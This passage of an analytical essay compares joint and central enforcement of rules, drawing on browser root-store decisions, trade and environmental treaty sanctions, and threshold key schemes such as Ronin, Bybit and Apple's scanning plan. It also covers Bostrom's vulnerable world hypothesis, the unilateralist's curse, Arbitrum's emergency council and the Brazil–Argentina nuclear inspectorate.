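Chrome also changes its list without accusing any authority of misconduct. DigiCert told its customers that, from 15 September 2027, Chrome will allow each authority at most two active roots, the top-level certificates from which its others descend. DigiCert will therefore switch to newer roots on 12 November 2026. It had already asked some customers to change roots if they wanted certificates issued from 1 July 2026 onwards to work in Chrome, and assured them that existing certificates would remain valid until they expired. Both changes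 show how closely authorities have to follow the browser makers' rules.

### How joint the decision is

Anyone can help detect violations, but judging them and acting on them is mostly up to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Each decides only for its own software. Microsoft's list included Fina, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not, so only some programs could have accepted the twelve certificates. Google's decisions don't even cover Chrome on iPhones, because Apple doesn't allow Google's list there.

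A certificate authority needs the trust of every major browser maker, because sites want certificates that work for nearly every visitor. Any one of these companies can therefore ruin an authority by dropping it. Google's decision alone is usually enough, since Chrome is the most widely used browser.

The Symantec decision was joint in form. Google made its final proposal after a long public debate and took account of replies from Symantec and Mozilla. Gerv (2017) announced on Mozilla's behalf that it would by default accept Google's dates as the consensus. Mozilla could have chosen other dates, but a later date would have been little help to a site whose Chrome visitors were already seeing warnings.

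Google also has a lot of discretion. Its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets one company's rules for organisations around the world. Google judged Entrust by whether an authority's value to Chrome's users exceeded the risk of keeping it. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but not about whether two signatures conflict. Google also runs logs and its own authority, Google Trust Services, which competes with the ones it judges. The certificates affected in the Chunghwa Telecom case included some in the name of Taiwan's cabinet. Google could detect, judge and punish a breach without anyone's help, so for Chrome's users the system is closer to central control than to joint enforcement.

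There is still a good case for letting browser makers decide. Websites pay the authorities, but false certificates harm the visitors, who have no say in which authority a site uses. Browser makers answer to those visitors, at least loosely. A maker that keeps trusting a careless authority exposes its users to false certificates, and one that drops a sound authority shows them warnings on sites that open normally in a rival browser. Each maker also protects its own users by dropping a careless authority, so it has less reason to leave the punishment to others.

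The alternatives have problems too. A vote among authorities would let the accused's competitors decide, and they may want its customers or fear the same treatment. Governments would struggle to condemn an authority they own or depend on, and no single government has power over all the authorities. Browser makers at least have to act in the open. Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced the 2025 decision on a forum that authorities and other browser makers also use. The incident reports behind the decision were public, so outsiders could check the basis for Google's complaints, though they could not overrule the decision.

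### Exclusion among states

Governments can also shut a rule-breaker out. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title word for enforcing a rule without force, by denying the violator the benefits of cooperation. They argue that a legal body can leave enforcement to others, usually states, and that exclusion can be coercive without violence. This was their reply to critics who say that international law isn't really law because it has no police.

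The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the injured state but controls when it may punish. A government that believes another has broken the trade rules must win a ruling from the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body before it retaliates. If the offender still doesn't comply, the body can authorise the injured state to withdraw trade concessions in proportion to the harm. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that this delay gives the offender time to correct itself and keeps the dispute from growing into a trade war.

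In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A government that lost a case could then delay retaliation indefinitely by filing an appeal, since the body could not hear it.

The Montreal Protocol limits substances that damage the ozone layer. Its members trade certain of these substances only with one another, and they can punish a violator by suspending its trading rights. Retaliation in kind makes no sense for a treaty like this, because nobody would gain if the other members released more of the substances too. Unlike trade retaliation under the WTO, a suspension binds every member, including those that the violation did not particularly harm.

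Suppose a treaty forbids its members to trade certain substances with outsiders. A country that has not joined can trade these substances with 100 others, earns 1 a year from each of them, and saves 30 a year by ignoring the treaty's limits. If 20 of the others have joined, staying out is worth 30 + 80 = 110 and joining is worth only 20. If 80 have joined, staying out is worth 30 + 20 = 50 and joining is worth 80. The two choices are worth the same when 65 have joined. Hathaway and Shapiro likewise expect exclusion to become stronger as more states take part, and think it may need a minimum number to work at all. Trade limits are therefore better at bringing the last countries into a treaty than the first, and a boycott of DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders would also be weak while few took part.

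Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade limits probably helped, but they were not the only reason. The treaty also had a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and chemical companies developed substitutes.

The treaty on trade in endangered species, known as CITES, works more like a browser. Customs officers in member states must turn away a listed animal or plant that lacks the right permit, whether or not the other country in the trade has joined. No tribunal has to rule first. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that this carries little risk of escalation because the standards are clear and the penalty is limited to the shipment.

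Where exclusion harms those who carry it out, a treaty can make it compulsory. The United Nations Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo against South Africa in 1963 and made it mandatory only in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro consider mandatory sanctions more effective on the whole because states have less room to free ride, but more governments have to agree before such sanctions can begin. Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions in 1963, but because the embargo was voluntary, they abstained instead of blocking it.

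### When exclusion works

Exclusion deters a party only if the party values the benefit at stake, others can withhold that benefit, and the party can't easily replace it. Browser makers can meet these conditions when they exclude a certificate authority. An authority is worth little if browsers don't accept it. Each maker controls its own list of trusted authorities, and an excluded authority has no other way to reach that browser's users.

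In 2011 Hathaway and Shapiro described Burma (Myanmar) as so isolated by sanctions that other states could hardly use exclusion to enforce any further rule against it. Exclusion is similarly weak against anyone who has already suffered the full penalty. An excluder that wants to influence later behaviour has to keep part of the penalty in reserve or offer a path to readmission.

Every country benefits from the ozone layer, and nobody can withhold that benefit from a country that breaks the rules. The Montreal Protocol instead lets members withhold trade.

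After Chrome and Mozilla decided to reject new certificates from Entrust, the company arranged to keep supplying customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com, as Cloudflare noted. Entrust therefore kept some of its business, which weakened the penalty. The exclusion still protected users, because browsers now relied on SSL.com's signature, and SSL.com could lose its own place on the browsers' lists of trusted authorities if it signed carelessly.

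Exclusion may hurt the parties imposing it more than the offender, even when the offender has plenty to lose. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The amount was a small fraction of what Antigua had requested and far too small to worry the United States. Antigua also relied heavily on trade with the United States, which supplied 58.2% of its imports in 2007 and bought 23.5% of its exports. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that exclusion favours the powerful, because everyone who shuts out a large partner also loses the benefits of dealing with it.

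Browser makers have a milder version of this problem. If too many sites depend on an authority, dropping it overnight would make large parts of the web unusable, and people might learn to click through the warnings. DigiNotar's customers had days to find another authority, while some of Symantec's had more than a year.

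## When separate parties fail together

A browser that requires receipts from two transparency logs gains little if one company owns both logs, or if both run the same faulty program. An extra key holder, voter or boycotter makes abuse harder only if they can stay honest when the others don't. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness makes several supposedly independent parties fail at once.

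### What a shared weakness does to a threshold

If each of five holders has a separate one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, a 3-of-5 threshold leaves a 0.86% risk of abuse. Suppose a single event, such as a thief finding a flaw in software that all five use, also has a 2% chance of capturing everyone. In the other 98% of cases the holders are as independent as before, so the total risk is 2% plus 98% of 0.86%, or about 2.8%.

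| Threshold | Risk of abuse if holders are independent | Risk with a 2% chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 2.05% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.001% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 2.09% |

No threshold brings the risk below 2%, because the event delivers every key at once. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 now cuts the risk by little more than a quarter, compared with a factor of almost 19 before, and it still raises the chance of a stall from 0.9% to 8.1%. Halving the shared risk to 1% would help more, lowering the risk under 3-of-5 to 1.8% without adding any stalls.

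It is also better for the holders to have separate risks than a shared one, even if each risk is just as large. Suppose the five holders use five different programs, each with its own 2% chance of a serious flaw. The risk under 3-of-5 is then 1.4%, and raising the threshold to 4-of-5 lowers it to 0.09%.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

The five laboratories could lose their independence in several ways, some easier to spot than others:

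| What they share | How it could open the freezer | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | A company buys three of them and tells their directors to turn their keys | Share registers, and contracts that let one party act for another |
| Software | One bad update exposes all five keys | A list of the programs in use and of who can change them |
| A source of information | All five rely on one testing firm, which wrongly calls an experiment harmless | The origin of each fact behind a decision |
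| A jurisdiction | Three are in one country, whose government orders them to open it | The location of staff, offices and equipment |
| A secret agreement | Three directors privately decide to run the experiment they had renounced | The gains each would make from a breach, since there may be nothing on paper |

Separate parties can share a weakness that stays hidden for decades. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson and colleagues, 2021) describes how American and German intelligence services covertly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that was the main supplier of cipher equipment to non-aligned countries. Governments that bought the equipment to protect their own secrets were therefore all exposed in the same way. The paper also describes how French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version, so that even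 dealers who did not know one another could be caught together.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerry Saltzer and Mike Schroeder proposed two design principles that apply here. "Separation of privilege" means relying on more than one party where possible. "Least common mechanism" means that users should share machinery only when they must. A threshold formally satisfies separation of privilege, but it can still fail if its designers ignore what the holders share.

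### Ronin: one company with five signatures

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved currency between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge that held their deposits. At least five of nine validators had to sign each withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine validators. The thieves deceived one of its employees and got into its systems. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

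If nine separate holders each had a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, requiring five of the nine keys would leave a 0.09% risk of abuse. If one company holds four of the keys and could lose them together, thieves would then need only one of the other five, and the risk is 4.1%. If the company can also use a fifth key, the risk is 10%, the same as if it held the power alone.

The nine validators also weren't watching independently for theft. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ETH.

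According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis originally chose a threshold of five because some validators were falling behind. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of nine, so any two missing validators could block a withdrawal, the kind of stall it had feared. Fortune (2022) also reported the new threshold and a plan to add validators. Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and set a long-term goal of more than 100. More validators would help if they had separate owners, but a company that ran most of them could lose control of them just as Sky Mavis lost control of its four.

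### Bybit: three signers and one false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. At least three people had to approve any transfer from the wallet that held the money. They approved this one because the thieves had altered what they saw on their screens.

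The signers were using Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's product for collecting approvals. Bybit said the thieves had compromised the credentials of one of that company's developers, and that forensic experts had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Bybit had an interest in saying so, but the supplier agreed in its own statement. The FBI attributed both this theft and the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers it links to North Korea.

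Asking ten signers instead of three would not have helped if all ten had trusted the same display. The signers could also have checked the transfer on the separate hardware device that stored their keys, but an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said they approved it without verifying its full details there.

Shared habits can also cause separate parties to fail together. Three signers might each check the device half the time. If they check independently, the chance that nobody checks is one in eight. If they follow the same routine, so that they all check or all skip it, the chance is one in two.

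### Apple's two-country rule

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. An iPhone would reduce each photo to a short code, or fingerprint, meant to stay the same when the photo was resized or cropped. The phone would then compare the code with a list built into its software, but only Apple's servers could read the result.

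The fingerprints would come from child-safety organisations. In the United States only one non-governmental organisation may legally possess images of child sexual abuse, so Apple could not check the list against the images themselves. A government might force an organisation to add fingerprints of other pictures to the list, such as a photo popular with protesters, and use people's phones to find its opponents.

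To guard against this, Apple (2021) promised to include a fingerprint only if at least two organisations in separate sovereign jurisdictions had independently submitted it, meaning that the same government did not control both. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of forcing a particular false entry onto its own organisation's list. If a second government must independently force the same entry, also with a 1% chance, the risk falls to 0.01%. But if the second government grants the first one's request half the time, the risk is 0.5%, so the rule only halves it.

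Rescorla, in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, objected that two governments could add each other's images, perhaps through an existing partnership such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple would have to accept it or change its definition of a jurisdiction. The danger also grows with membership because any two organisations are enough, and the number of pairs that could collude rises from one with two organisations to 45 with ten.

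Apple had already answered this in its document. Its servers could open only low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple's reviewers would then check the copies and report the account only if the photos showed child abuse. A false entry would therefore achieve nothing unless somebody also coerced the reviewers. Outside auditors could confirm that each entry came from two organisations, and Apple said it would refuse any request to add other material.

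Human review is a real safeguard because reviewers judge the photo itself instead of trusting the list. An audit is weaker because, as Rescorla noted, it would show that organisations in two countries had supplied an entry, but not that the image behind it was illegal. Both safeguards also depended on Apple, which would employ the reviewers, write the software and decide which organisations counted as separate. Abelson and colleagues doubted that Apple could always resist pressure. The company had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

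The 30-match threshold also assumed that errors were independent. Apple chose it to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. Rescorla considered the method reasonable for accidental errors, but not if someone deliberately made harmless pictures with matching fingerprints. One attacker could then cause all 30 errors. Apple planned to catch such pictures with a second, independent fingerprint check before the human review.

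Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and told Wired in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). The head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, protested that the plan could have removed millions of abuse images while respecting privacy. Apple (2023) replied that it could not build such a system without ultimately endangering its users' security and privacy. It feared that scanning for one kind of content would create demand to scan for others, and that a tool designed for one government could lead to demands from more. These objections apply to scanning in general, so the withdrawal does not show that the two-country rule, which nobody ever tested, would have failed.

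### Counting separate failures

One way to measure the parties' independence is to count the fewest separate failures that would give an attacker control. Ronin's threshold of five keys suggested that it would take five failures. But two owners held enough keys between them to meet the threshold, and because of the forgotten permission, compromising one owner was enough.

A group should repeat the count for each thing its members might share. Suppose two of the five laboratories belong to one university, and four store their keys with the same program. Opening the freezer takes three keys, which could come from the university and one other owner, or from the shared program alone. The group should start with the lowest count, so here the laboratories should change their software before they worry about the university.

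Attendance records are another way to test whether holders fail together. If five holders are each away on 10% of days for unrelated reasons, any given two should both be away on 1% of days. Add a 2% chance of an event that keeps everyone away, and each is away on about 12% of days. If those absences were unrelated, two holders would both be away on 1.4% of days, but the shared event raises this to 3%. Corruption is too rare and too well hidden to measure this way, but a group could occasionally send its members a harmless false request and see how many catch it.

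Such counts often reveal a centre that the designers overlooked. *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy* (Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 15 years of research on decentralised systems and examined what remained centralised in each design. Volunteers run most of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, but a small closed group maintains the list of its relays. File-sharing networks that treat all computers equally tend to end up relying on a few powerful ones. SecureDNA, a system for screening DNA orders, divides its secret key but keeps a single administrator.

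Troncoso and colleagues conclude that decentralisation improves security mainly by forcing an attacker to compromise several independent authorities. Without that requirement, a decentralised system may be more fragile than a central one, because it has more places to break in and no single body can watch over all of them.

Blockchains have the same problem despite their thousands of participants. *In Code We Trust* (Gazi, 2025) argues that the governance of major blockchains is significantly centralised. The argument is legal, but Bitmine's nearly 12% share of Ethereum's stake supports the general concern.

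### Building independence

Using different software reduces the risk of shared failures but doesn't remove it, because programmers working separately can make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Separate programs are still worth having, but multiplying their failure rates together can understate the chance that they all fail at once.

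Staggering updates can also keep separate parties from failing together. Troncoso and colleagues point out that the developers of Tor and Bitcoin publish code but cannot install it on other people's machines. Anyone who coerces the developers must still get a bad update past the operators, who can inspect it first. The five laboratories could get some of this protection by never updating more than two key stores in the same week. They would have to make exceptions for urgent repairs, and an attacker might present a bad update as an urgent repair.

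To avoid a repeat of Bybit's loss, each signer could read the recipient and amount from a separate device, preferably from another manufacturer, and say them aloud before anyone signs. This takes longer, but the others would notice if a signer skipped the check.

A shared funder can link parties that are otherwise independent. If one foundation pays for all five laboratories, it can threaten all their budgets at once. Separate funders reduce this risk, as do long grants that no funder can cancel over a single decision.

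Choosing varied members is harder than it looks. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* warns that the people who turn up to community consultations are usually activists, academics and professional participants. Even a large panel of such people may represent only a few points of view.

### Rivals as key holders

Parties with opposed interests are less likely to collude. The Cosmos Institute traces this idea to the American federalists, who wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Proposals to check AI chips with duplicate processors made by rival blocs rely on the same idea. Apple's rule would have been stronger if it had required organisations from countries that distrust each other, because Russia and Belarus would then have needed a much less likely partner.

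But rivals also refuse reasonable requests, out of suspicion or to win a concession elsewhere. Suppose that replacing friendly laboratories with rivals cuts the chance that all five collude from 2% to 0.5%, but doubles each one's chance of withholding its key, from 10% to 20%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the risk of abuse falls from 2.8% to 1.4%, while the risk of a stall rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. Switching to rivals is worthwhile only if abuse is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a stall.

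Even this may be too hopeful, because members of a bloc tend to refuse together. If a decision needs consent from both blocs, a dispute between two governments can block it, no matter how many laboratories are willing.

The laboratories could reduce the problem by requiring a key from each bloc to open the freezer but letting either bloc lock it. A dispute would then delay vaccine research without breaking the norm. Requiring both blocs' consent would not work for the panel that punishes violators, because a violator's own bloc could block every verdict against it.

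## Joint enforcement compared with a central authority

A single authority could punish a violator over the objections of the violator's bloc, and it would not have to wait for anyone's key. Some people therefore think that the most dangerous technologies need central control, however well several parties might manage the rest. Their case has four premises:

1. Some harms are so great that a single breach is intolerable.
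2. Joint enforcement is too slow, and leaves too many gaps, to prevent every breach.
3. One authority would leave fewer gaps.
4. The danger from that authority is smaller than the danger it prevents.

The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the strongest version. He imagines different laws of physics under which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

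Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. He thinks general protection would require far stronger policing within states and far stronger governance above them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth its dangers.

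### When one breach is enough

A boycott deters the wool merchant because he wants to go on trading, but it does not deter someone who expects to die in his own attack. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and had the means, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. Even if enforcement stopped 99% of them, the remaining 80 would each destroy a city.

No such technology exists yet, as far as anyone knows. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have the weapons. When a danger depends on something scarce, guarding that thing may be enough. Bostrom accepts this as a partial solution. He suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own synthesis machines. But this protects only against dangers that depend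 on the guarded item, and only while it stays scarce.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that technologies grow out of one another in traceable steps, so researchers could map the dangerous ones in advance. A map would help governments target controls narrowly, though it could also show attackers where to look. The methods he cites mostly rank options in established fields such as aerospace, which is much easier than foreseeing an unknown weapon. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

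### Slow agreement and missing members

Bostrom's main evidence for the second premise is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that they might destroy each other, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind. If a blogger explained how to turn a published result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger all the others.

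This is a strong argument against waiting for a danger to appear before negotiating. It is weaker against joint powers set up beforehand, since most of the delay comes from agreeing on the rule and who may enforce it. A world authority would need the same negotiations, and governments would probably resist more because they would be giving up more. Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower could impose a solution instead. That would avoid the negotiations but make the fourth premise harder to defend.

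### Whether one authority would miss less

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what complete policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

A worldwide system would leave plotters no country to hide in, but it would still make ordinary mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, that would be about 800,000 people, or a hundred for each of the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the system also missed 1% of the plotters, 80 would remain free, the same number as before. The third premise therefore requires an authority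 that is almost perfect as well as universal.

A single authority would also find it harder to discover that its rules were wrong. Countries that regulate a technology differently can learn from each other's results, which they couldn't do if the whole world followed one rule. The Cosmos Institute argues that oncologists learn how well AI works in cancer medicine by using it, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance.

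### The danger from the authority itself

Bostrom says little about the objections to his remedy because he considers them well known, but he warns readers not to conclude that they are weak. Complete surveillance could help a despotic government defeat any rebellion. A world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for surveillance that a decent government builds and a worse one could switch on.

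One group can quickly capture control that is split among several holders. Three briefcases, each with a different holder, controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and Bostrom mentions that the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point had all three.

He replies that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a cruder one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. This works only if the careful system keeps its safeguards during the crisis, when governments will most want to remove them.

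The fourth premise depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose joint enforcement leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade, and a world authority would cut this to 0.1% but have a 2% chance of becoming a tyranny. The authority would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points and add a 2% chance of tyranny, so it would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 45% as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks a worldwide tyranny would last forever may consider it just as bad.

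Ćirković adds that oppression may produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after her ordeal in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect on total risk would be small. Since nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon, he thinks that halving the size of this group might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Doubling it should then add a similarly small amount, which makes this objection less serious than capture.

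Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to consent before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information she needed. The leading argument for central control thus relies on joint consent to make that control tolerable. The system would then be open to abuse and stalling, like any other shared power.

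### The most eager and the most reluctant

People who mean well can also do great harm if each may act alone. Suppose twenty laboratories could each publish a method for making a virus more contagious. Publication would be harmful, but each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. All twenty judge correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one publishes. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, even if no one is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this tendency the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

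In the model, each actor estimates an act's value with a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Requiring joint consent removes this danger but allows one mistaken party to block a beneficial act. The table also includes a beneficial act that each of the twenty laboratories has a 5% chance of misjudging as harmful.

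| Approvals needed | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 64% | Almost zero |
| 2 of 20 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 20 | 7.5% | Almost zero |
| 11 of 20 | About 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 90 million |
| 18 of 20 | Almost zero | 7.5% |
| 20 of 20 | Almost zero | 64% |

When parties must agree unanimously to act, the most reluctant one decides whether they do. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Some vetoes serve national interests, but the most reluctant member would still decide even if all five cared only about the common good.

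A single decision-maker also avoids the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would work, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the example, a single authority would approve the harmful act 5% of the time. This is much better than letting all twenty laboratories act alone, but much worse than a majority vote. But if all twenty laboratories rely on the same adviser, the vote is no better than a single authority.

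Actors who cannot hold a vote can still allow for the curse. A laboratory that favors publishing should ask why nobody else has published. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when two actors could act, or 1 when four could.

Some historical cases support acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In one failure, Thomas Austin released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, and they destroyed large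 areas of farmland. Neither case could have killed millions of people, so such examples are weak evidence about the acts that worry Bostrom most.

### Speed and accountability: an emergency council

Some blockchains have emergency councils, small groups that can change the system's code without waiting for a general vote. On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, holders of the ARB token make decisions through ArbitrumDAO. Arbitrum also has a Security Council of twelve members, nine of whom must approve an emergency action.

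The council used this power twice in 2026. On 18 April, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and the council then froze 30,766 ETH of it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to the night of 21 April in US Eastern time, but it must have happened a day earlier, because The Block reported it in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) soon after midnight on the 21st. The council added code that could send an instruction in the thieves' name, used it to move the money to a holding address, and restored the original code, all in one step. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's voters can release the money.

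On 29 October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the council moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB out of the thieves' reach at 00:08 UTC on 30 October. The vote on returning these assets was due to end five weeks later, on 4 December.

The release of the Kelp money was slow too. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), the vote in early May was 90.96% in favor. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* explains that this was only the second of many steps, with a three-day delay and then a formal vote of about two weeks still to come.

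These cases weaken the claim that joint enforcement is always slow. Nine people can act together quickly if they already have the authority and others have prepared the code. But the April freeze still came two days after the theft and caught only about a quarter of the money.

Robby Greenfield, commenting on Arbitrum's notice, called the freeze the right decision but pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate other users. Others asked when the council could use this power and who could request it, and complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria.

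The frozen money also raised the question of who is responsible for a decision made by many people. Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the money, arguing that it belonged to North Korea because North Korean hackers had stolen it. ForkLog's *New York Court Bars Arbitrum from Unfreezing 30000 Stolen ETH* reports that their lawsuit treated ArbitrumDAO as a general partnership. Under American law, general partners can be personally liable for the partnership's debts, so this classification could make people hesitate to vote.

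A federal judge allowed the vote and the transfer to go ahead without deciding who owned the money. yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that she protected voters from any accusation of violating the freeze order. The recipient, Aave LLC, agreed to obey that order once it had the money. The court could protect thousands of voters because one identifiable company had agreed to be held responsible in their place.

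In the October case, Binance offered to pay the council members' legal costs and liabilities without limit. Without such protection, people may refuse to serve on an emergency council. But a promise from the party that wants the money back could make members more willing to act for rich victims than for poor ones.

Hu and Rong distinguish two ways accountability can fail in decentralised systems. Either nobody can identify who is responsible, or the responsible person can no longer change the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a blockchain program that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. A central authority can at least be found and shut down, but holding it accountable requires a court or parliament that it does not control.

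### Cost and legitimacy: two nuclear inspectorates

Brazil and Argentina ran nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s without opening all their plants to international inspectors. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. In 1991 they created their own inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency, so neither can outvote the other.

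Later that year, the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants worldwide. The IAEA takes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions. This guards against collusion, since two neighbours that both wanted a bomb could agree to overlook each other's breaches. Either inspectorate can report a breach on its own, but governments decide whether to punish it. Brazil or Argentina may suspend or end their agreement if the other seriously violates it, and the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where a veto may block any response.

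Two inspectorates cost more than one. The agreement requires them to avoid unnecessary duplication, and they coordinate visits and share equipment, but inspectors from both still have to check the same material. In return, the governments got a system they were willing to accept, because each could tell its public that it was inspecting its neighbour as well as being inspected. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

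ABACC doesn't deserve all the credit, because relations had already improved in the 1980s as both countries returned to civilian rule. It also didn't end disputes with outsiders. In 2004 Brazil, citing industrial secrets, would not let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges at Resende, and it took months to agree on partial access. The case is still good evidence that states may accept mutual inspection when they resent a rule from above, but it is weaker evidence that mutual inspection can create trust between governments that are still hostile.

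### Adaptability: the pause in gene splicing

In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a way to lift the unilateralist's curse by consensus. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conclusions into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

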